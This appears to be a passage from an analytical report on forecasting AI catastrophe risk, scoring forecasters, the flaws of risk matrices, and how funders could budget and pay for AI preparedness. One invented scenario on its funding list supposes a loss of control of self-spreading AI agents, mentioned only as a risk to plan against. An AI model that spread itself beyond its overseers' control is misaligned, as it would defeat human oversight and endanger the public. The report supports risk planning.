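The difference between slow and rapid progress is roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, which matches the Institute's description, but more than twelvefold for 2030. Anyone estimating a near-term entry therefore has to decide first how fast AI is likely to improve.

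Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the 50 deaths in the other question. Most entries on a funder's list fall between the two, so the panel's figures can serve as limits but can't be used directly as estimates for those entries. The 2% chance by 2050 is about 0.08% a year.

The panel's estimates appear lower than the Delphi experts'. Its medians imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, whereas the Delphi experts gave 10% or more to each of 18 kinds of catastrophe, most of which required far more deaths to count. Part of the difference comes from the Delphi study's broader definition, which includes harm to democracy and privacy. Still, a funder's list would be very different depending on which of the two panels they had consulted.

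A tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July but covered AI's benefits, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports. In September the Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models. Four leading models gave a median of 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 6% by 2050, three times the experts' figure. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

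The Forecasting Research Institute trusts these forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July. That is decent evidence that AI models can forecast ordinary questions, but only weak evidence that they can forecast catastrophes. The models also search the web before answering, according to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so they may simply find the experts' published answers. Their forecasts are probably best used as a cheap second opinion, with the advantage that they cover intermediate thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage.

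Whoever runs a panel must also choose how to combine the answers. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10% (invented figures). The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.3%, nearly eight times the median. The median is safer if the 10% is a careless answer. But if all five experts are equally likely to be right, expected loss should be calculated from the mean. Publishing only the median also hides the disagreement.

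### What happened to the 2022 forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offered prize money to 169 experts and superforecasters, who spent months trying to persuade each other. Few changed their minds. The median AI expert ended with a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of extinction.

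By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks, and experts were less wrong on them than superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts.

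The results aren't evidence that the experts were also right about catastrophe. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so a funder should pay several forecasters instead of looking for the best one.

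### Why ordinary scoring barely rewards accuracy

Funders who pay for good forecasts usually use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, forecasters get the smallest penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

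With rare events, though, the incentive to be accurate almost vanishes. Suppose the hospital scenario has a 0.1% chance, and a forecaster pays $1,000 times her penalty. If she says 0.1%, her expected penalty is 0.000999. If she says 1%, it is 0.00108. The difference is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, so exaggerating the risk tenfold costs her about 8 cents on average, which is too little to justify an afternoon of research. The funder would have to raise the $1,000 to more than $1.2 million to make the same mistake cost $100.

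The logarithmic rule is stricter, with a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows the average cost of a wrong forecast under both rules when the true chance is 0.1% and each point costs $1,000.

| Forecast | Cost under the quadratic rule | Cost under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 cents | Unlimited |
| 0.01% | 0.08 cents | $1.40 |
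| 1% | 8 cents | $6.74 |
| 10% | $9.80 | $99.65 |

The logarithmic rule penalizes the tenfold exaggeration about 80 times as much, and its penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited if the catastrophe happens. A funder could not collect an unlimited penalty, so it would have to set a minimum forecast. As long as no catastrophe happens, the person with the lowest forecast still gets the best score under either rule, whether she studied the question or just assumed that disasters don't happen.

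Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little can be learned from a track record. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the quadratic rule, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

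Those numbers depend on the test's setup, in which forecasters answer different questions and only one question in a hundred has a true chance below 1%. A funder could instead ask both people about the same set of rare events. If about 330 unrelated events each had a 0.1% chance, there would be a 72% chance that none happened. If none did, the record would favour "0.1%" over "1%" by 20 to 1. This would help check whether someone habitually exaggerates small risks, but not whether she understands AI, because most of the events would concern other things.

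### Nearer questions and reciprocal scoring

A funder can score forecasts of earlier events that make a catastrophe more likely, without waiting for the catastrophe itself. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

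The same study reported that OpenAI's o3 model already appeared to match such a team, so a funder would now have to ask about tests that models have not yet passed. If the results are due within a year or two, the funder can soon pay the forecasters who predicted them correctly. But this only rewards people for forecasting the tests, because nobody can score the judgement that the risk would jump from 0.3% to 1.5%. The 2022 tournament gives little reason to think that people who are good at forecasting the tests are better at making that judgement.

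Reciprocal scoring deals with the second part by paying forecasters to predict what another panel will say. The idea is that if both panels work hard on the question, the truth is the most obvious answer for them to agree on. Suppose a forecaster starts with $1,000 and loses $500 for every factor of ten between her answer and the other panel's median. A tenfold error then costs her $500 instead of 8 cents, and the funder can pay her within weeks.

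Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. Researchers tried it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring. But they doubt that the result carries over to AI catastrophes. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess the other panel's answer. For human extinction caused by AI, more effort may turn up very little evidence, and forecasters can base their guess on the 2022 tournament's published medians.

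A forecaster who privately believes the chance is 0.1% but expects the other panel to say 1% would lose $500 by answering honestly. Forecasters might therefore herd towards an old published figure, and the panel would appear to agree more and more without having learned anything. A funder can reduce this risk by asking separately for each forecaster's own belief, paying for new evidence in the written reasons, and using new questions that have no published median.

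Reports also need to distinguish what a forecaster believes will happen from what she expects a panel to say. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after readers noticed an error involving a question that asked forecasters to predict the panel's answer, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### The case against using these probabilities

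Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes a justification to the people who lose by it. An expert estimate of 10% counts as a justification only if the experts can explain how they arrived at it.

They argue that nobody can put a sound probability on AI extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. That leaves personal judgement, which people might reasonably trust if forecasters had a good record with similar events, but no such record exists. The estimates also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the highest quarter of AI experts' estimates put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, at least 100 times any estimate in the lowest quarter of superforecasters'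 estimates.

Averaging the forecasts does not help if most forecasters are biased in the same direction, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they are. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. A shared bias in election forecasts would become obvious after a few results, but one in extinction forecasts never would. Even a 1% chance of extinction seems to justify drastic measures, so a small error in an unsupported estimate could have enormous consequences.

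They say the logarithmic rule may add to the bias, because a forecaster who is unsure does better by choosing a figure near the top of her range. This point is weaker than the others. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, her best answer is about 0.5%, which is near the top but is also the correct figure for calculating the expected loss.

They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote in a new preface that newer estimates are no more rigorous. They also explain there that they favour forecasts in general, and that Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. In the original essay, they accept that forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their objection therefore applies fully to a government that wants to restrict AI development,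 but much less to a charity deciding how to spend its own money on hospital drills.

### Deciding without a reliable number

One reply is to give up single figures and use ranges. The calculation for the hospital entry had a range of 0.006% to 1.6%. That looks useless, but some decisions come out the same anywhere within it. Suppose that blocking outside connections during tests would cost $200,000 a year and prevent a tenth of the expected loss. If the event would cost $40 billion, the measure is worth its price whenever the yearly chance is above 0.005%, so a funder can go ahead without settling the argument. A measure with the same effect that cost $5 million a year would need a chance above 0.125%. Here the range does not give an answer, and it makes sense to pay for better estimates first. (These costs and effects are invented.)

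Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would make it worse. The reader added that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

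The other reply is that people who refuse to name a probability still use one implicitly. A government that turns down the $200,000 measure because it costs too much is acting as though the yearly chance were below 0.005%. It might have other reasons, such as doubts about whether the measure works, but it ought to state them. Ezra Karger, an economist who works on LEAP, says in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both experts and superforecasters may be wrong, but once their numbers are public, other people can say where they disagree and why.

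This is a good argument for writing the estimate down, though it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. An official who could not defend 0.005% in public can't defend 1% either, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a policy needs stronger justification when it takes something away from people.

Even a good estimate can mislead readers who don't know what it assumes. Another reader of their essay complained that it is unclear whether probabilities of AI doom take into account people's efforts to prevent it. If astronomers were certain they could deflect any asteroid, an estimate that included deflection would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. The reader would leave human action out of the asteroid estimate, but saw no clear way to do the same for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product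 development. A forecaster might put the hospital scenario at 0.1% only because she expects the developer to run its drills every month. Estimators should therefore give two probabilities for each entry, one with the proposed preparation and one without it, because a funder is paying for the difference between them.

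## Ranking the list and dividing the money

Once each entry has a probability with and without preparation, a funder can work out what its money buys. For example, a fund might have $100 million a year and four scenarios on its list, each with a proposed $50 million package of preparations that would cut the expected loss by a small percentage. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Cut from a $50 million package | Loss avoided per dollar |
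|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyberattack by AI agents | 10% | $200 billion | $20 billion | 0.5% | $2.00 |
| B: AI-assisted pandemic | 0.3% | $10 trillion | $30 billion | 0.4% | $2.40 |
| C: loss of control of self-spreading agents | 0.1% | $20 trillion | $20 billion | 1% | $4.00 |
| D: wave of AI fraud | 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion | 2% | $2.00 |

The last column is the expected loss that a package avoids, divided by its cost. C's package cuts an expected loss of $20 billion by 1%, or $200 million, which is $4 for every dollar spent. The fund can afford two packages, so it buys the ones for C and B, which together avoid $320 million of expected loss a year. It buys B's package instead of a second one for C because C's first package already contains the most effective measures. A second would avoid about half as much loss, or about $2 per dollar, which is less than B's $2.40.

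### Three ways to rank

Many organisations would rank these scenarios on a risk matrix, a likelihood-impact grid like the UK register's. Suppose the likelihood score is 1 below 0.2% a year, 2 up to 1%, 3 up to 5%, 4 up to 25% and 5 above that, and the impact score is 4 for losses from $10 billion to $100 billion and 5 for anything larger. Multiplying the two scores gives A and D 20 points each, B 10 and C, the best purchase on the list, only 5. A fund that followed the grid would buy the packages for A and D and avoid $200 million of expected loss instead of $320 million.

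Ranking by expected loss works better. It puts B first, but A and C tie at $20 billion, even though C's package avoids twice as much loss as A's. The ranking shows how dangerous each scenario is, but not how much of that danger the fund's money would remove. If a new method could cut D's losses by 5%, D's package would return $5 per dollar and the fund should buy it first, even though D has the smallest expected loss of the four.

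Money should therefore go where an extra dollar avoids the most expected loss. Averages can hide waste, since a programme that avoids $3 of loss per dollar overall may include a final $50 million that avoids nothing. The information company Wolters Kluwer similarly suggests that businesses stop debating whether a probability scores 3 or 4, map the possible accidents, and set priorities among the barriers that would prevent them.

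### How grids get the order wrong

Besides giving coarse scores, grids can rate the smaller of two risks higher, as Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top likelihood rating on a US military grid, but an ounce counts as negligible and 10 pounds as marginal or critical. The grid therefore rates the weekly leak high and the more frequent leak medium, even though the more frequent leak spills 52.5 pounds a week.

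*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains why no choice of scores can fully fix this. On a chart of likelihood against impact, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a risk with twice the impact needs only half the likelihood. The cells of a grid have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve has to cut through them. Each cell it crosses contains risks both above and below the curve, and a risk in one cell can be smaller than a risk in a neighbouring cell with a lower rating.

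Cox also showed that if a grid meets a few modest conditions, its whole row for the least likely events must be green. One condition is that every risk in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell. Another is that a slight rise in likelihood and impact must not turn a risk from green straight to red. The lowest likelihood band runs down to zero, so even its most severe cell includes events that will almost never happen. Scenario C belongs in that row, so the grid would have to colour it green however many trillions of dollars it might cost.

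Grids do worst when the likely risks are mild and the unlikely ones severe. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, each risk's likelihood and impact add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A simple grid rates a risk low if neither number is high and medium if one of them is. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 is rated low, with an expected loss of 0.14, while a risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and an impact of 0.05 is rated medium, with an expected loss of 0.035. In this example every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so ranking them at random would work better than using the grid. The fund's list has the same pattern, since the order of its scenarios by probability (D, A, B, C) is the reverse of their order by loss.

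Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked how much this matters in practice. They took 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, with frequencies from less than one in a million to 90%, and placed them on a grid with criteria adapted from Britain's National Health Service. The severe infections were mostly the rare ones, which is the condition Cox's argument requires, yet the grid ranked the medium risks above the low ones. The researchers found reversals only after they added data points generated from the trend in the real ones. They concluded that grids can inform decisions but shouldn't determine them.

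They also found that the grid's low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, which is the more serious fault for a list of AI catastrophes. C's package could return anything from nothing to $8 per dollar, depending on where C's risk falls within the "below 0.2%" band of the fund's grid.

People make further mistakes when they draw and read grids. According to the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, most of the oil-industry papers examined had inconsistently coloured grids, with some red cells holding smaller risks than yellow ones. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a test in which members of the public used the grid design from the UK's 2020 National Risk Register to decide which risks were worse. They got 11 of 18 questions right. If each question compared two risks, guessing would have scored about nine.

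### How easily the fund's choice could change

The return on C's package falls in proportion to C's probability. At 0.05% a year, half the fund's estimate, the package returns $2 per dollar, the same as the packages for A and D, so C keeps its place in the ranking only while its probability is above that level. One quiet year is no reason to halve the estimate, but two competent panels could easily differ by more than a factor of two.

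The fund should worry just as much about the estimate that C's package would cut the expected loss by 1%. If the cut were only 0.5%, C would also drop to $2 per dollar. This estimate is sometimes easier to check, for example with a shutdown drill.

The cost of a mistake also depends on whether the fund overestimates or underestimates C's probability. If the true probability is 0.02%, C's package avoids $40 million of expected loss and A's avoids $100 million, so choosing C's would cost the fund $60 million. If the true probability is 0.5%, C's package avoids $1 billion, so choosing A's would cost the fund $900 million. A fund that can't decide between these two estimates should keep C's package.

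The figures for A and B are less reliable because attackers can adapt to new defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that terrorists gather information and compare attacks before choosing one. If A's package protects power companies, the people directing the AI agents may turn to hospitals, in which case the expected loss will fall by less than the 0.5% in the table. The estimators should ask what an attacker would do after seeing the new defences.

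### Jones's model of a national budget

The fund takes its $100 million as given. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a country should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use about that figure. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces.

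That sum would be the right amount to spend only if money could remove the whole risk, so Jones adds assumptions about how much it can remove. The table shows his main inputs.

| Input | Baseline | Range in his simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
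| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

The remaining risk after spending x is δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)], where δ₀ is the starting risk, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Because of the exponential term, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The country spends until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if people spent it on themselves.

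With the baseline inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These results ignore future generations. If people also value a future population as large as today's, the average rises to 18.4%. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

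The invented fund's rule helps explain the zeros. In Jones's baseline, eliminating all the risk that spending can remove would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that risk, and the country has ten years to spend. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 and by 10 gives 3, so the first dollar avoids roughly $3 of loss. If the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar avoids only 30 cents of loss, so the country should spend nothing. The same is true if the money is one-fifth as effective, because the first dollar then avoids only 60 cents.

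So the best budget falls faster than the risk. It is 8.3% of GDP at a starting risk of 0.5% and zero at 0.1%. The LEAP experts' estimate for 2030 is between the two, at 0.3%, and includes disasters that kill only a tenth of humanity. Some preparations may be worth funding even when the best budget is zero. Jones assumes one level of effectiveness for a whole national programme, and individual measures, such as blocking outside connections during tests, may do much more good for the money.

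The 65.1% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose. He treats every starting risk between 0% and 2% as equally plausible, so only one run in 20 has a risk below 0.1%. Someone who finds 0.1% as plausible as 1% would get many more zeros. The simulations give people who already put the risk near 1% a reason to support a large budget, but not people who put it far lower.

It is also unclear what the money would buy, a question the economist Danial Lashkari raises in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Most proposals for reducing the risk, he notes, also affect how companies develop AI, so a country can't easily choose its safety budget separately from the pace of development. He put all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, roughly the same as Jones's lower figure. It is hard to believe that a country could spend that much on safety within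 a few years without wasting much of it.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should spend a significant amount, but doubts that it will. She compares AI with asteroids. She roughly estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to halve the risk from dangerous asteroids, which lowered each American's ten-year chance of being killed by one by about 12 in a million. That is $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model, even though only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may count extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Only the first explanation would be a reason to lower Jones's figure.

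### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about measures against nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. The programme they propose for the United States would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety.

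Shulman and Thornley expect the programme to lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefits might come only at the end of the decade, so Shulman and Thornley discount them by 7% a year, the highest rate the government tells its agencies to use. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't rely on concern for future generations.

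The weak point is the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But on their cautious assumptions, the programme would cost more than it is worth if the true figure were below about 0.06 points.

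We also learn little about AI alone from the calculation, because work on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the costs they list, and most of the rest is for pandemics. A good return on the whole programme doesn't guarantee a good return on each part, so a government would have to repeat the calculation for each measure, as the invented fund does for each package.

Shulman and Thornley argue that returns fall steeply as spending grows, because the best measures are funded first and because measures reduce each other's value. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential), so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and monitoring water supplies would halve the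 second, so either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. Once the government has paid for one, the other removes only 0.25 points. The invented fund's packages could reduce each other's value in the same way, so it should recalculate the last column of its table after each purchase.

Another limit is what citizens are willing to pay. Cost-benefit analysis is based on how much people would pay to be safer, so it rarely justifies a budget that most of them would reject.

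### When tiny probabilities take the whole budget

One problem with ranking by expected loss is that a big enough loss can outweigh any probability, however small. Suppose someone adds scenario E to the fund's list, in which AI wipes out humanity in some exotic way, and gives it a one-in-100-million chance each year. They count ten trillion people who might otherwise live in the future and value each life at $10 million, so the loss is $100 million trillion and the expected loss is $1 trillion a year. A $50 million package that cut the expected loss by just 0.1% would return $20 per dollar, and a second package half as good would return $10. The fund would spend its whole budget on E and have nothing left for C and B. If a critic lowered E's probability a thousandfold, its supporter could restore the expected loss by assuming a thousand times as many future people.

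Shulman and Thornley make a related complaint about some arguments from longtermists, people particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today to reduce that risk by a minuscule amount. Voters would not accept that, so Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base their policy on such arguments.

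The fund could exclude E by setting a probability floor, such as ignoring any scenario with a yearly chance below one in a million. This rule is simple, but the choice of floor is arbitrary and could exclude serious risks. NASA puts the yearly chance of an asteroid that could collapse civilisation at about one in 700,000, according to Chevalier, so a floor of one in 100,000 would rule out a danger that scientists understand well and can act on. An estimator who disliked C could also split it into 2,000 narrow versions, each with a one-in-two-million chance, and the fund would ignore them all. To prevent this, a fund that uses a floor should apply it only to broad entries.

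A cap on spending per scenario would reduce the damage but not eliminate it. If no scenario could receive more than $50 million, E would get one package, C would get the other, and B's money would go to a scenario that nobody can check.

It is better to cap the loss by counting only the 8 billion people alive today. E's loss then falls to $80,000 trillion and its expected loss to $800 million a year. Its package returns less than two cents per dollar, so the money goes back to C and B. One objection is that future people matter too, which Shulman and Thornley address by adding whatever today's citizens are willing to pay on their behalf. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe and then rebuild. People who care most about the distant future will find that too little, but they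 can try to persuade others to pay more.

Diminishing returns lead a large fund to spread its money across more scenarios than a small one. Suppose each further package for a scenario does half as much as the one before. E's packages would then return $20, $10, $5 and $2.50 per dollar, and a fund with $300 million would buy four of them and still have money for C and B. The invented fund has only $100 million and would spend all of it on E.

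A fund could instead reserve a share of its budget, perhaps 10%, for very unlikely scenarios and divide the rest in the usual way. Within the reserve, E might still rank first, but it could receive at most $10 million. That would be enough to pay for better estimates, or to find out whether a strange scenario has any plausible chain of events behind it. The 10% is as arbitrary as a probability floor, but a poor choice does less harm, because a scenario just below a floor gets nothing.

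The fund can avoid some of these arguments by choosing measures that help in several scenarios. Suppose a $50 million emergency planning package cuts the expected losses from A and C by 0.2% each and from B by 0.1%. It would avoid $110 million in expected losses, or $2.20 per dollar spent, slightly less than B's package. But if C proved impossible, this package would still return $1.40 per dollar, while C's own package would return nothing.

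Shulman and Thornley give a real example of this, pandemic preparation. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures they propose would cost. A government could justify those measures by the pandemics it has already seen, and also get some protection against an AI-assisted one without agreeing on its probability. Preparations that work only against runaway AI agents can't be justified by another use, so the case for them still depends on an estimate of C.

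## Funding the people who do preparedness work

Once the fund has chosen its packages, it has to pay people to carry them out. Many work outside AI companies and government, in universities, small non-profits and specialist firms. The fund can pay them before the work, while they stand ready, or after they have succeeded. The timing determines who loses money if the work fails.

### Five ways to pay

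| Method | What the funder buys | When it pays | Who loses if the work fails | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | A team's effort on an agreed plan | Before or during the work | The funder | Research with an uncertain result |
| Standing contract | The ability to respond at short notice | Every year, with or without an emergency | The funder, unless it can withhold money after a failed drill | Response teams, monitoring, spare capacity |
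| Prize | The best solution to a set problem | After a test | Everyone who entered and lost | Tools that judges can test |
| Advance purchase commitment | A product that meets a written specification | On delivery | The developer | Equipment with no ordinary market |
| Retroactive funding | Work that has already proved valuable | Months or years afterwards | The investors who financed it | Risky projects whose results soon become visible |

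Funders usually support preparedness work through project grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest charitable funder of AI safety, typically offers $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to a listing of its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. A grant allows people without savings to start work, but they receive the same money whether the results are excellent or useless. Their main incentive to do good work is the hope of another grant. Two years is also long enough for a study but not for an emergency team, which may first be needed in year nine.

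A standing contract pays a team to be available, as a town pays its fire brigade. The funder needs to link some of the fee to things it can observe in a quiet year. Suppose it promises a team a $1 million bonus for performing well in a catastrophe that has a 1% chance each year. The bonus is worth at most $10,000 a year to the team. If the funder instead withholds $200,000 of the annual fee until the team passes an unannounced drill, the team has a strong reason to prepare every year. (These figures are invented.)

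Prizes move the financial risk to the entrants, which limits how much they will spend. If ten equally good teams compete for $5 million, each can expect $500,000 and has little reason to spend more than that. The US defence research agency DARPA used prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built software that finds and repairs flaws in other programs without human help, and the winner received $4 million. In the final, the entries found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. A prize is well suited to that kind of test, but it doesn't pay anyone to maintain the software afterwards.

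In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that doesn't exist yet. A government could promise $50,000 each for 1,000 devices that cut all of a data centre's outside connections within a minute, provided they pass its tests. The developer bears the risk of failing to build one, while the government may pay for devices it never needs. Developers must believe that a later government will honour the promise, so it helps to put the $50 million in a separate account at the start.

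### What the United States learned from buying vaccines

The United States has used several of these methods to prepare for pandemics and biological attacks. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines that have few other customers. In the first large contract, the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million on delivery of 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable and missed a deadline for a clinical trial, so the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. Because payment was due on delivery, the government had not spent the purchase money, but after two years it had no new vaccine. That month, Congress created an agency that could also pay companies during development.

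A similar promise worked well for Covid-19. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine, and deliveries began that December. Pfizer could finance the development itself, whereas VaxGen depended heavily on a single product. A funder that wants small teams to build AI safety equipment should therefore expect to pay for some of the work before delivery.

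The government also paid for readiness, with a much worse result. In 2012 it chose Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore available for making vaccines in a pandemic, and in 2020 it agreed to pay the company $628 million, mostly to reserve space there. Inspectors warned of problems at the factory that year. In early 2021 Emergent contaminated enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for up to 15 million doses, and congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses had been wasted. The government had paid to keep the factory available without making sure it could do the job. A funder of AI response teams could make the same mistake by paying for a list of experts and never calling them.

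### Who pays for AI preparedness

Charitable funders publish what they spend on AI safety, but none of them separates out drills, monitoring and emergency response. Their totals usually include alignment research, which may prevent a catastrophe by making AI systems reliably do what people intend, but won't help a hospital cope if one happens.

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) is the broadest list of funders, though its figures are often the author's best guesses. They add up to about $550 million for 2025, but this total counts some money twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the total. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for a fellowship with the team.

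The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has promised far more than it has paid. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience in October 2025. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, went to American community groups, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that in early June 2026 the foundation was still finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Zaremba leads the resilience programme, which covers biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only part of the money would therefore pay for preparedness, meaning detection and response. The funder bulletin treats the $130 million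 as already granted. On 1 October the foundation's website still linked to Zaremba's post as the latest news on the programme.

OpenAI itself has separately promised $1 billion for cyber defence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The company will provide AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, starting in the United States. If OpenAI values its tools at the price customers pay, the help may cost it much less than $1 billion.

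Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, paid the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, $156,770 to study how the US government could notice early signs of dangerous AI and contain an incident. This is the clearest example of a preparedness grant and also one of the smallest. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* argues that most donors concentrate on preventing the release of dangerous systems and neglect what happens afterwards. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports five more grants from that period, worth about $1.2 million. One grant of $301,600 pays for standing groups that help about 130 organisations share information and respond together. About two-thirds of the money went to testing AI models and making test results comparable.

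The British government's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project to fund alignment research. The fund had more than £27 million by February 2026 and offers most projects £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

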